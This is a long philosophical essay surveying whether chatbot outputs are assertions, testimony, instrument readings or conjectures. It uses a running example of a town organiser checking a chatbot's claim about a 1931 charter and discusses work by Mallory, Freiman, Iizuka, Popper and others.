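A person or company might assert things through a language model, which philosophers call proxy assertion. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Nickel thinks responsibility for a machine's speech likewise belongs to people or companies, if it belongs to anyone.

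Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use models to make proxy assertions, but they distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit for that person's assertion. A press officer chooses her own words and makes assertions about what her minister thinks, and he can dismiss her if she misrepresents him. A model seems more like a press officer because it also composes its own sentences, but a press officer must herself be open to sanction. Williams and Bayne conclude that the idea of a proxy does not explain how a chatbot could assert anything. It can still explain how a person asserts something with a chatbot's help, provided the person endorses the words.

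### Almotahari on cooperative speech

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that models assert nothing because they cannot cooperate. The argument starts from Paul Grice's idea that a conversation is a joint activity in which each person tries to say what its purpose requires. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take account of what the other person wants from the conversation and act accordingly. If the other person wants information, this normally means giving a relevant and true answer. Suppose I ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, and when she begins to explain, I say that I was just curious and wish her luck. I have let her down, because my question committed me to helping.

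Respect of this kind calls for respect in return, since otherwise one person would be freeloading on the other's efforts. If chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would therefore owe it to them. But someone who closes the browser tab in the middle of an answer owes the chatbot no apology, whereas someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence does owe one. Almotahari infers that today's models have no discursive respect and so cannot be cooperative speakers. (Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots, but some gamers also feel bad about hurting a virtual dog without believing that it is real.)

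Almotahari uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should, and holds that this requires the ability to cooperate. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers seem to learn from it in the same way. Almotahari argues that they learn differently, because the employee passes on knowledge by trying to get things right for the passengers, while the computer may be more like a monkey whose calls are reliable signals.

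The weak step is the one about closing the browser tab. Closing it may be harmless simply because a program cannot be hurt, as Almotahari also suggests. That would explain why users owe the chatbot nothing, but a program that cannot be hurt might still be disposed to fit its answers to what users want to know. Almotahari replies that such a disposition would not be respect, because respect in a joint activity places the other person under an obligation. This account of respect makes the conclusion easier to reach but less important to readers. The organiser wants to know whether the chatbot tends to get charters right, and it could tend to get them right without being owed anything.

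The argument does explain what the organiser loses by learning that a source is uncooperative. If he discovered that the archivist had no interest in helping him and was saying whatever came into her head, he would have an undercutting defeater for what she told him. Almotahari adds that a hearer in this position may still gain knowledge if he has independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. The bored tour guide with the carefully checked script is uncooperative but reliable, and a chatbot may be too.

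### Fictionalism

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) makes the more radical claim that outputs are literally meaningless. Philosophers have explained the meaning of words by the speaker's intentions, by the conventions the speaker follows, or by a causal chain linking the words to what they are about. Mallory argues that the outputs of current chatbots have no meaning on any of these accounts. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the same conclusion, arguing that models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires.

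People nevertheless read outputs as meaningful. Mallory wants to explain this without calling them deluded, so he proposes that they are taking part in a pretence. In make-believe, an object can serve as a prop regardless of what its maker intended. For example, an actor can use a banana as the knife that stabs Caesar. Similarly, a string of letters on a screen can prompt a user to imagine that someone has told him something.

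Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that even a simple program could produce delusions in normal people. Mallory points out that if the secretary had really believed the program was intelligent, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed in a pretence, like someone who cries at a play, and did not want a colleague reading about her private life.

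People can also learn about the real world through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. According to Mallory, a person who "asks" a calculator for a sum is pretending too, and learns the answer because the calculator's outputs reliably match arithmetic. A Ouija board allows much the same pretence, but its messages do not depend on the facts. Within the pretence, the chatbot has told the organiser about the ban, but whether he can learn anything about the real charter from this depends on how the chatbot works.

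Williams and Bayne object that this account makes chatbots no closer to being real speakers than calculators are. Mallory accepts that both are only props, though chatbots are more convincing ones, just as recent video-game characters are more convincing than Pac-Man. A more serious problem is that the organiser is not pretending when he prints the ban on a leaflet. Mallory can say that the organiser took the claim out of the game, but the claim must then have content he can check against the charter. It seems simpler to say that the sentence has its ordinary English meaning but nobody has asserted it, just as nobody asserts the "if" clause of a conditional. The view that models assert nothing therefore does not require their outputs to be meaningless.

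### Identical texts and the LessWrong policy

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the essayist TsviBT argues that a person's text and a large language model's (LLM's) can deserve different treatment even when the words are identical, because readers care about the thinking that produced a text and want its author to stake some reputation on it. Suppose the archivist and the chatbot produce the same paragraph about the charter. The organiser can ask the archivist what she is unsure of and what else she considered, and he can trust her less in future if she turns out to be wrong. TsviBT thinks a model's text offers nothing like this, because it has no author who is still thinking about the matter.

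Readers also need to trace claims to their origins. In one of TsviBT's examples, Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that she is a cheat. Both got their information from Eve, so David has only one source against Alice, though he seems to have two witnesses. The problem gets worse when people post outputs without saying where they came from. If ten residents post the chatbot's claim about Sunday markets, the town seems to have ten witnesses, and Kant's test of consulting other people will give the wrong result.

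TsviBT is right that identical texts can deserve different degrees of belief, because how a sentence was produced affects how likely it is to be true. The claim that nobody can question a model's text is less convincing. Readers objected that models can look things up and correct themselves when a task requires it. TsviBT replied that models do not carry out the kind of investigation that leads to interesting new concepts. Such investigation might matter a great deal in a philosophical essay, but the organiser only needs a search that finds the right clause.

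One commenter under TsviBT's essay compared two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. If the number leads instead into a loop that never includes 1, a computer can confirm this, no matter who or what found the number. The second post collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if a model had made them up. The argument about testimony therefore applies only where readers depend on the author's word, which they don't for a proof that a computer has checked. For the claim about the charter, readers depend on the author's word until someone opens the charter and checks.

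Another reader observed that even if models had minds, their text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it. LessWrong, the forum where these comments appeared, relied on much the same point when it changed its rules in March 2026. Its announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, quotes TsviBT's synopsis but says that the rules apply whether or not models have mental states, because someone other than the poster produced the text.

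The rules cover text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors must put such text in a marked block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. They need not mark code or text that a model has only lightly edited. They may also use facts and arguments they found with a model's help, as long as they do not borrow its wording. Software scores posts for signs of machine writing, and the site automatically rejects those that score too high, including posts by established members.

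The announcement justifies this on the grounds that unmarked text would mislead readers about its author. A reader might ask an author why he is so confident of something, only to learn that he did not write the sentence and, on rereading it, is not that confident. Editing by a model can have the same effect on a smaller scale, because it adds qualifications and changes words in ways that authors easily miss. A moderator said in the comments that the whole purpose was for posts on the site to remain testimony. Posts often contain phrases such as "I was surprised by", which may describe an experience nobody had if a model wrote them.

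Neel Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result. He asked whether authors could declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. The moderator replied that he did not trust people to judge this correctly, and that even experienced members got it wrong too often. He did allow light editing of dictated text, and said he would consider exceptions for authors who asked before publishing. The moderator's worry is reasonable, because an author who has read a fluent paragraph several times may feel that it states his own view and be mistaken about his grounds, an error Kant called persuasion. But the software can detect only style. An author who copies a false claim from a chatbot and rewrites it in his own words complies with the rules, although he is then at least asserting it himself.

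### Who answers for an output

Suppose the organiser pastes the chatbot's paragraph about the charter into the town newsletter under his own name, without changing or checking it. He is answerable for it because he has presented it to his readers as true. TsviBT denies that people can escape this responsibility by explaining afterwards that they were only posting a model's text. The organiser's readers reasonably assume that he has some grounds for the claim, but he could not give any if a stallholder asked how he knew. Their trust in him is therefore misplaced, even if the ban was real. If he had labelled the paragraph as a chatbot's answer, he would have asserted only that the chatbot produced it, and perhaps implied that it was worth reading.

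A furniture shop's support bot tells a customer that she can return a sofa within 60 days, when the shop's policy allows 30. The shop put the bot on its website to deal with customers on its behalf, so she can reasonably hold the shop to the answer. Green and Michel describe a similar case in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system produces. Williams and Bayne note that such cases depend on a blanket endorsement. The shop might try to avoid giving one by printing "answers may be wrong" under the chat window, but it can hardly disown the bot's answers about returns while inviting customers to rely on them.

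*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues against assigning responsibility to a chatbot's owner in this way. It claims that people can make sense of talking to chatbots only by attributing the speech to the chatbots themselves, so they must either broaden their notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak. But the customer can say "the bot told me 60 days" and still know that only the shop can refund her. The shop's responsibility also does more to protect her than to give her evidence that the bot is right. The shop can make the 60 days true by honouring them. If the bot tells her that the sofa's frame is oak and it isn't, the shop may have to compensate her, but perhaps nobody there knew what the frame was made of.

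When the organiser reads the answer in a private chat, nobody has endorsed it. The developer's staff have never seen the sentence. The developer may be responsible for selling an unreliable product, as a manufacturer is for a faulty batch of thermometers, but that is different from vouching for what the charter says. The chatbot may behave as though it were answerable. *Beyond bullshit* describes a user who asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot, which was running a Llama model, for links to its sources. It replied that it could not provide any and apologised. When the user asked why not, it replied that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements, and repeated the apology. An archivist who twice refused to show the charter would lose the organiser's trust, and she would have a reason to mind. The chatbot's apology does not make anyone answerable for the claim about Sunday markets, though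 the organiser will be answerable if he repeats it to the stallholders.

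## The view that outputs can pass on knowledge

People learn a good deal from machines that cannot be held responsible for their outputs, and some philosophers think that readers can come to know things from chatbots in much the same way. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) gives the example of a car's navigation system announcing that road number 31 is closed. If the road is closed and the system is seldom wrong about closures, most people would say that the driver now knows it is closed, although he hasn't gone there to look.

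Their case is strongest for well-known facts. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, compares hearing from a friend that Jimmy Carter was the 39th president of the United States with getting the same answer from ChatGPT. The person who asks her friend knows that it was Carter if the friend is reliable about presidents, even though she won't consult an archive and the friend probably never has. If ChatGPT gets such questions right at least as often, it is hard to see why someone who reads its answer would not know it too.

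The chatbot's answer also depends on the facts. If Carter had lost the 1976 election, millions of pages would have been different, and training would have made a different name the probable answer. The lottery case has no such dependence, because the odds against a ticket are the same whether or not it won.

Philosophers who accept that outputs can pass on knowledge still disagree about whether the chatbot is an instrument, something between an instrument and a person, or a speaker in its own right.

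### Outputs as instrument readings

Someone who reads 26 °C off a good thermometer knows the temperature, even though the thermometer has no beliefs. Ernest Sosa, whose account Iizuka discusses, sets two conditions for being justified in believing a reading. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it work repeatedly or having heard from others that it does. Someone who has practised French with a chatbot for a year, while a teacher marked the results, meets both conditions for questions about French grammar. That experience doesn't give her a basis for assuming that the chatbot is reliable on questions about charters.

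This account fits the reliabilist half of Hila's theory. Hila argues that people cannot reason through most of what they believe, so they take it from processes that others have made reliable. Students rely on textbooks, and commuters cross bridges without knowing the equations the engineers used. A model trained on well-founded text can be another such process. But Hila also thinks that only people who understand the reasons for a claim can produce knowledge, and that everyone has a duty to keep evaluating the sources they depend on. A pure externalist would drop both requirements and say that a reader gains knowledge from a true output if the system is reliable on questions of that sort, even if the reader has never considered how reliable it is.

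Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that philosophers designed their accounts of instruments for pointers and lights. A fuel gauge shows half full because the tank is half full, and the driver only has to recognise the position of the needle. These accounts cover the gauge and the driver's eyesight but leave out the content of sentences. That omission makes them incomplete, but it doesn't rule out treating a chatbot as an instrument, since researchers can measure how often its sentences are true.

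Sentences, however, go wrong in a different way from pointers. Freiman and Boaz Miller argued that no instrument is reliable, because none is perfectly accurate. Iizuka replies that someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 should conclude only that it is about 1:55, and the clock is accurate enough for that. A reader can likewise believe something vaguer than an output states. From the sentence about the ban, the organiser might conclude only that small towns often restricted Sunday trading in the 1930s. That conclusion is safer, but it doesn't tell him what his own town did. Unlike a clock that is half a second slow, an answer that describes the neighbouring town's charter may not be even roughly right about his town.

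Iizuka calls this regarding a source as an instrument, and people can do it with human sources too. In Landes's example, a would-be insomniac always understates how long he slept, but a listener can still use his reports by adjusting the figures upwards.

### Outputs as a kind of testimony

Most theories of testimony exclude machines. Freiman attributes this to the assumptions that a testifier must intend to tell someone something, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something that people can trust rather than merely rely on. In a 2023 talk to the University of Oxford's Metaphysics and Epistemology Group, Elizabeth Fricker called the outputs of ChatGPT and phone navigation systems fake testimony. But she had earlier granted that a passenger who discovers that a station announcement is automated still has her basis for believing it, which suggests that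 something can be a good source without being testimony.

Freiman agrees that machines have no intentions, but points out that some testimony does not depend on intentions. Readers learn about Sylvia Plath's life, for example, from diaries she did not write for them. He therefore proposes a category of "AI-testimony", between human testimony and instrument readings. A person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if an AI system produces a true statement, no human directly takes part in generating or delivering it, and the person experiences it much as she would a human's statement. A virtual assistant's report of 2,414,347,324 doses of Covid vaccine, based on World Health Organization data, qualifies because no person had thought of that particular sentence. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads does not, because a person composed the words.

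This definition is too generous. If the town did ban Sunday markets but the chatbot's sentence was a lucky guess, the organiser meets every condition without knowing about the ban, just as someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time. Freiman could require the system to be reliable, but his category would then differ from an instrument reading mainly because the output consists of sentences and feels like conversation. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI systems can testify but considers an intermediate category unnecessary.

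In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that new definitions do little to help people decide what to believe and can exclude interesting cases. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay may not count as AI-testimony on Freiman's definition because the student selected it, but the professor seems to have learned from it in the relevant way.

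Bell proposes instead that we reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it has a mind. Physicists reason similarly when they model gas molecules as billiard balls. Bell adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's conditions for a good analogy. The model (here, the human testifier) and the thing it represents (the AI system) must share observable properties, these properties must produce or ground the feature of interest in the model, and no known difference between the two may break that connection.

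Suppose two chatbots disagree about the charter. People choosing between two human experts look at their track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks these considerations carry over to AI systems, because they all bear on which source is likely to be right. This seems correct for track records but more doubtful for agreement. Three archivists who have each read the charter give the organiser more evidence than one, whereas three chatbots may agree because their developers trained them on the same careless web page. Bell lists training data among the features of AI systems that have no human counterpart, but doesn't think the differences affect this case, though his own third condition suggests they do. Still, the method is useful because, unlike Freiman's definition, it prompts the organiser to ask which differences matter.

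*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) offers a more modest way to connect outputs with testimony. It argues that models inherit the products of testimony but not the standing of a testifier. These products support an output only if corrections that people made in response to the facts survive text selection and training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources, exact wording or defeaters. If that is right, a model could retain much about how councils wrote charters in the 1930s but not which town had which clause, or that a letter to the newspaper corrected an earlier report.

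### Chatbots as full speakers

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis" holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026), with knowledge, beliefs and desires that its use of language reflects. They argue that people make sense of a chatbot by attributing a whole set of attitudes to it at once. For example, a user asks for a cheap restaurant near the station and then mentions that she is a vegetarian, and the next answer leaves out the steakhouse. The natural explanation, as it would be for a hotel receptionist, is that the chatbot remembered the station, understood what she said and wanted to help.

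Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have built human peculiarities into their theories of language and mind, and should remove them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* replies that we know how ChatGPT works, and that Cappelen and Dever leave important questions unexplored. Knowing how a system works does not by itself show that it has no beliefs, since a complete account of the brain would not show that people have none. But it provides a rival explanation of the restaurant answer, so the fact that we can easily describe a chatbot as a person is weak evidence that it is like one.

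*AI Wellbeing* (2025) offers a different argument, based on existing theories of belief. It concerns language agents, which combine a language model with stored sentences about their situation and plans. On Jerry Fodor's theory, believing something involves having an inner sentence that plays the right part in producing behaviour. A language agent's stored English sentences play this part, so the theory implies that the agent has beliefs. Theories that define belief by how a system is disposed to behave and reason also imply this, but theories that require a system's inner workings to resemble human psychology may not. The argument applies less clearly to a chatbot that answers a single question and stores nothing.

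Even if Cappelen and Dever are right and the chatbot sincerely believes that the charter banned Sunday markets, the organiser is no better off than he was with the confident stranger at the bus stop, who may also have been sincere. Many philosophers think that speakers can pass on only knowledge they have, and a chatbot that formed its belief by filling in a typical charter would have none to pass on. Jennifer Lackey requires the statement to be reliable rather than the speaker to know it, and a chatbot could make reliable statements without believing anything. Being a full speaker therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for giving a reader knowledge, and the organiser mainly needs to find out how accurate the chatbot is about charters.

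### What a first-time user may believe

The organiser might have no experience of chatbots. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, describes a similar problem in which a new neighbour, whose honesty you know nothing about, tells you that the main road is closed. A reductionist would want positive reasons to think her reliable, while an anti-reductionist (or non-reductionist) would let you believe her unless you had a reason not to.

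Global reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general, such as Hume's observation that reports usually match the facts, while local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Fricker, a local reductionist, says the hearer should ask what best explains the speaker's remark. A friend who claims to have seen flying saucers may be joking, mistaken or right, and on Fricker's view the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about.

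On this view, a first-time user has no justification for believing the sentence about the charter. He has no record of the chatbot's past answers, and if he learns how models work, he can explain the sentence without assuming there was a ban. He may have read that chatbots are usually right, but a local reductionist would ask whether the writer had tested them on anything like this, and how the user knows the writer is reliable.

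On Tyler Burge's version of anti-reductionism, the presumption in favour of belief covers any intelligible message from a rational source, so a user who takes the chatbot's fluent answer as a sign of such a source may seem justified. But fluent language used to be good evidence of a rational speaker because hardly anything else produced it. Anti-reductionists must say whether their presumption extends to machines, or only to people and to things that a user reasonably mistakes for people. If it does extend to machines, the first-time user may be justified in believing the answer until he learns about made-up details. But if the chatbot is unreliable about charters, he would still not know that there was a ban.

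The philosopher Adam Carter is more optimistic, because he thinks that users can filter what ChatGPT produces. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the reader judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an output he believes is true:

P(true | believed) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

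Suppose that 600 of 1,000 outputs are true, and the reader correctly judges 90 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. He believes 540 true outputs and 40 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the outputs he believes are true. A mediocre source can therefore give a discerning reader mostly true beliefs. But if he does no better than a coin toss, he believes 300 true outputs and 200 false ones, so 60 per cent of the outputs he believes are true, the same proportion as in the source.

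Iizuka does not claim that actual readers are as good as the first of these. People learn to spot human errors and lies from signs such as hesitation, and it is unclear whether chatbots' false outputs have similar signs. Readers may also misapply their usual filters because they unconsciously treat the chatbot as a person. The organiser would probably take a clause number and the exact fine from a human informant as signs that the informant had looked at the document. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem.

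DuVall argues that users can treat a model as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but cannot treat it as a credible ordinary testifier under reductionist, anti-reductionist or hybrid theories. Someone who uses a chatbot regularly and sees where it fails has some of the positive reasons for trust that reductionists require, and is better than a first-time user at the filtering on which Carter's optimism depends. In practice, then, reductionism and anti-reductionism differ most about complete beginners.

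### Which error rate applies to the charter

Suppose researchers ask the chatbot 1,000 questions and it gets 950 right, or 95 per cent. Forty of the questions concern obscure local history, and it gets only 20 of those right, or 50 per cent. The answer about the charter is both an answer from the chatbot and an answer about obscure local history, so either rate could be used to judge its reliability. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference-class problem.

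The organiser should not use the overall figure of 95 per cent, because he knows that his question concerns a small town's charter, and the test shows that this makes a large difference. The overall figure would suit someone who knew only that the organiser had asked the chatbot something. For the same reason, someone planning a picnic in January should not rely on the average temperature for the year.

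Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. Here that would be obscure local history, though even 40 questions give only a rough figure. The figures for narrower classes are less reliable. If only four of the test questions were about charters and the chatbot got three right, its real success rate on charters could be well above or below 75 per cent. If he kept narrowing the class, to market clauses in charters and then to market clauses in 1931, it would eventually contain only his own question. The chatbot's success rate in that class is either 0 or 100 per cent, and he cannot tell which without knowing the answer.

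Reichenbach's rule does not help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the test also included 100 questions about legal documents, eight of which were among the 40 on local history, and the chatbot got 90 of the 100 right. The charter question belongs to both classes. The totals of 20 out of 40 and 90 out of 100 are consistent with the chatbot getting all eight shared questions right or all eight wrong. So the organiser cannot use them to work out the chatbot's accuracy on questions that belong to both classes, and averaging the two rates would be arbitrary.

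Reliabilism has its own version of this problem, called the generality problem. Reliabilists must say which process produced a belief, but every belief results from many processes at once, some reliable and some not. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection against Goldman. It is especially awkward for the instrument account because a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, answers questions on almost any subject.

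A reasonable reply is to group answers by how they depend on the facts. A model learns the name of the 39th president from a great many texts that agree, but it may produce the clause about markets only from texts about other towns. These are different ways of producing a sentence, even though the model selects tokens by the same procedure, just as a thermometer that is accurate in a living room may be useless in an oven. This grouping supports using the figure for obscure local history unless the chatbot finds and displays a scan of the right charter. Its answer then depends on that scan and belongs with other answers based on documents.

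The organiser usually cannot observe how the model arrived at a sentence, so he has to infer it from clues such as the obscurity of the town and the lack of a source. These clues suggest that the model is right about half the time in such cases. That is better than chance for a question with many possible answers, but a person who is right about charters half the time does not know what they contain, even when he is right. The organiser could not gain knowledge of a charter from such a person, so he cannot gain it from the chatbot either.

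Reliability can also vary with the wording of a question. "Which clause of the 1931 charter banned Sunday markets?" assumes that there was a ban, just as Fisher's request assumed that John Major had fallen into a pond. A neutral version would be "Did the charter restrict market days?" A model's score on neutral questions may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on leading ones. Defenders can reply that leading questions also affect human witnesses, and nobody concludes that witnesses never provide knowledge. The sensible response is to ask neutral questions. This works when a user notices what his question assumes, but the organiser may well have heard about the ban from a neighbour and assumed it without thinking.

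### Accountability and unknown error rates

Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, argues that even a very reliable system can fall short as an adviser. People who rely on a machine plan on the assumption that it will work, whereas an adviser gives them reasons to weigh. A credible human expert is knowledgeable and truthful. A model cannot be motivated by truth as a person is, so Löschke replaces truthfulness with three design rules. The model should not nudge users towards a decision, tell them what they want to hear, or claim expertise it lacks. It should clearly mark its fields of competence and point out gaps in reliable information. Under the third rule, the answer about the charter would have needed to say that the chatbot had no good source for the clause.

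In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) also demand accountability. Following Brandom, they argue that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons in discourse. Machines cannot answer for their outputs, which limits when an output can serve as a reason for belief. They also warn that people may end up responsible for claims they never made.

The usual reply is to look for responsibility among the people who build and operate the system. Freiman recommends this, but concedes that so many people contribute to an output that it can be hard to say who is responsible for what. A better reply is that knowledge does not always require accountability. Readers can learn from Plath's diaries although she can no longer answer for them, and passengers learn about trains from automated announcements. Accountability gives a hearer evidence of accuracy, because people who will suffer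 for their mistakes tend to be careful. A user who has good evidence of accuracy from elsewhere can do without accountability, as he does when he relies on a well-tested thermometer.

Users seldom have such evidence, and this reply makes that a more serious problem. Most people who consult a chatbot have never seen its error rate, and the organiser is unlikely to find one for small-town charters. A pure externalist answers that he doesn't need such evidence, since a child can learn the time from a clock without any idea of how often clocks are wrong, and a reader can likewise learn from a reliable chatbot that Carter was the 39th president. But this doesn't help a reader decide which outputs to believe. If he trusts the answers about Carter and the charter equally because both are fluent, he gains knowledge from one and perhaps a false belief from the other, and he can't tell which is which.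 Sosa's condition, that the user must have some basis for assuming reliability, is therefore worth keeping.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose conditions that could supply this basis. They accept the reliabilist idea that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. They focus mainly on systems that pursue information on their own and shape what people know. To deserve trust, such a system must be demonstrably competent, be falsifiable and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. They also say that people need technical means of tracing where information came from, and protected "knowledge sanctuaries" to preserve their resilience.

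For the organiser, demonstrable competence would mean test results on questions like his, rather than a single overall score. Falsifiability would mean that the answer was specific enough to be proved wrong, and preferably that it included where to check. The clause number helps because he can compare it with the charter, but until he does, it makes a false answer more convincing. Virtuous behaviour would include admitting ignorance. A record of origin would show whether the clause came from a scan of the charter, a local-history page or no particular source. It would also help people who read AI outputs without realising it. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI systems generated about 9 per cent of US news articles in whole or in part, and a reader who doesn't know which ones cannot apply the right error rate to them.

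These conditions answer the objection about unknown error rates only if someone has tested the chatbot and published the results in enough detail. We ask less of a stranger who gives us directions, which seems right, since a chatbot answers many more people. Even if a developer met the conditions, it might have to report that its chatbot gets half of its answers about obscure local history wrong, and the organiser would still not know whether the town had banned Sunday markets.

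## The view that an unchecked output is a conjecture

The organiser can use the chatbot's answer without believing it. He can treat "The town's 1931 charter banned markets on Sundays" as a conjecture, a proposition put forward for testing without claiming that it is true. On this view, a reader should neither believe nor dismiss an unverified output. Magnus asks how a reader should decide whether to believe a chatbot's output, and one who treats it as a conjecture can postpone that decision.

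The chatbot's answer is worded as a plain statement, complete with a clause number and a fine, so readers have to decide for themselves to treat it as a conjecture. The view is therefore more about what readers should do than about what outputs are. Someone who thinks that models assert nothing can hold it, and so can someone who regards a chatbot as an instrument whose error rate he doesn't know.

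### Testing a claim without believing it

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances through conjectures and attempts to refute them. In the lecture *Science* (Popper, 1957), he recalls that in 1919, when he was a student in Vienna, few of his circle would have said they believed Einstein's theory of gravitation. They admired it because it made a risky prediction. The theory implied that the sun's gravity bends light, so stars that appear close to the sun should seem to have moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare their positions with those in a photograph taken at night. If Arthur Eddington's expedition had found no shift, it would have refuted the theory.

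Popper contrasts this with the psychologist Alfred Adler. He once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who had not seen the child, explained the case at once and said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that Adler's experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. The theory could explain anything a child might do, so no child's behaviour could count in its favour.

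The sentence about the charter is more like Einstein's prediction, because anyone who reads the relevant clause could show it to be false. The organiser could also collect confirmations, such as Sunday bans in neighbouring towns or a sermon against Sunday trading. But he would probably find these whether or not his own town had a ban, so they test the claim very little.

Iizuka suggests retreating to a vaguer claim, which is safer to believe. But a reader who treats the output as a conjecture to be tested should keep the clause number, because it shows where to look and makes the claim easier to refute.

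Popper also denied that passing tests ever makes a theory probable. His view is more plausible for a theory about all matter than for a clause that the archivist can read aloud, and one can treat outputs as conjectures without accepting it.

### When a claim is worth pursuing

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished two questions about a theory, a distinction that *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops. The first is whether the evidence is good enough to treat the theory as true, which Laudan called acceptance, using the word more strictly than Cohen does. The second is whether the theory is worth pursuing. Peter Achinstein describes pursuit as including making an idea precise, working out its consequences and testing them, but not believing the idea or even thinking it probable. Scientists can therefore pursue two incompatible ideas at once, though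 they could not consistently believe both.

Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, offer a simple model of when pursuit is worthwhile, building on work by Nyrup. Someone who investigates a claim ends up adopting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each result has a value *v*, a cost *c* and a probability *P*, given that the person investigates. The worth of pursuing the claim is the expected value minus the expected cost:

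W = [v(adopt)P(adopt) + v(reject)P(reject) + v(undecided)P(undecided)] − [c(adopt)P(adopt) + c(reject)P(reject) + c(undecided)P(undecided)]

Suppose the organiser would spend up to 60 minutes to settle whether there was a ban, whatever the answer, and gains nothing if he stays undecided. A visit to the archive takes 20 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of settling the matter. If he thinks the ban is 50 per cent likely to be real, he has a 45 per cent chance of adopting the claim and a 45 per cent chance of rejecting it. The expected value is 0.45 × 60 + 0.45 × 60 = 54 minutes, so W is 54 − 20 = 34. If he thinks the ban is only 10 per cent likely to be real, the probabilities become 9 and 81 per cent, but the expected value is still 54. A claim can therefore be worth testing even when it is probably false, unless the organiser is already so sure of the answer that he has little to learn.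 If the charter had burned and he had to search old newspapers for two days, W would be far below zero, however plausible the ban was.

Physicists used a similar argument, on a much larger scale, to support the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. According to Duerr and Fischer, researchers expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or excluded it.

The pressure from local churches that the chatbot mentioned would explain a council ban on Sunday markets, and people tend to find a claim more believable when it comes with an explanation. Nyrup argues that a hypothesis's power to explain things is mainly a reason to pursue it, and criticises the argument that it is also a reason to accept it. The chatbot's explanation makes the ban worth looking up, but a model can produce an equally good explanation for a ban that never existed.

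### Models as sources of conjectures

Woodruff and Hewitt propose that people use language models as "Knowledge-Building Partners", which support an inquiry but have no authority over its results. They argue that outputs fail the conditions for knowledge because a model has no reflective control over its reasoning, does not maintain a claim under pressure to revise it, and is not committed to it. This may show that the model does not know what the charter contained, but it doesn't rule out a reader learning from the output, since people learn the temperature from thermometers, which also lack all three. The stronger reason for treating the charter sentence as a conjecture is that the organiser has no good evidence of how accurate such answers are.

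Some scientists already treat the outputs of other AI systems as conjectures. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Curtis-Trudel and colleagues quote structural biologists who call its predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". A prediction takes seconds, whereas finding the shape by experiment or simulation can take weeks or months. AlphaFold is sometimes overconfident, for instance when it predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has none, so biologists generally still want experiments. However, they are better placed than the organiser to judge a prediction, because they know how AlphaFold performed on proteins it had not seen before and which kinds it handles badly, and they can compare each prediction with what they know about similar proteins.

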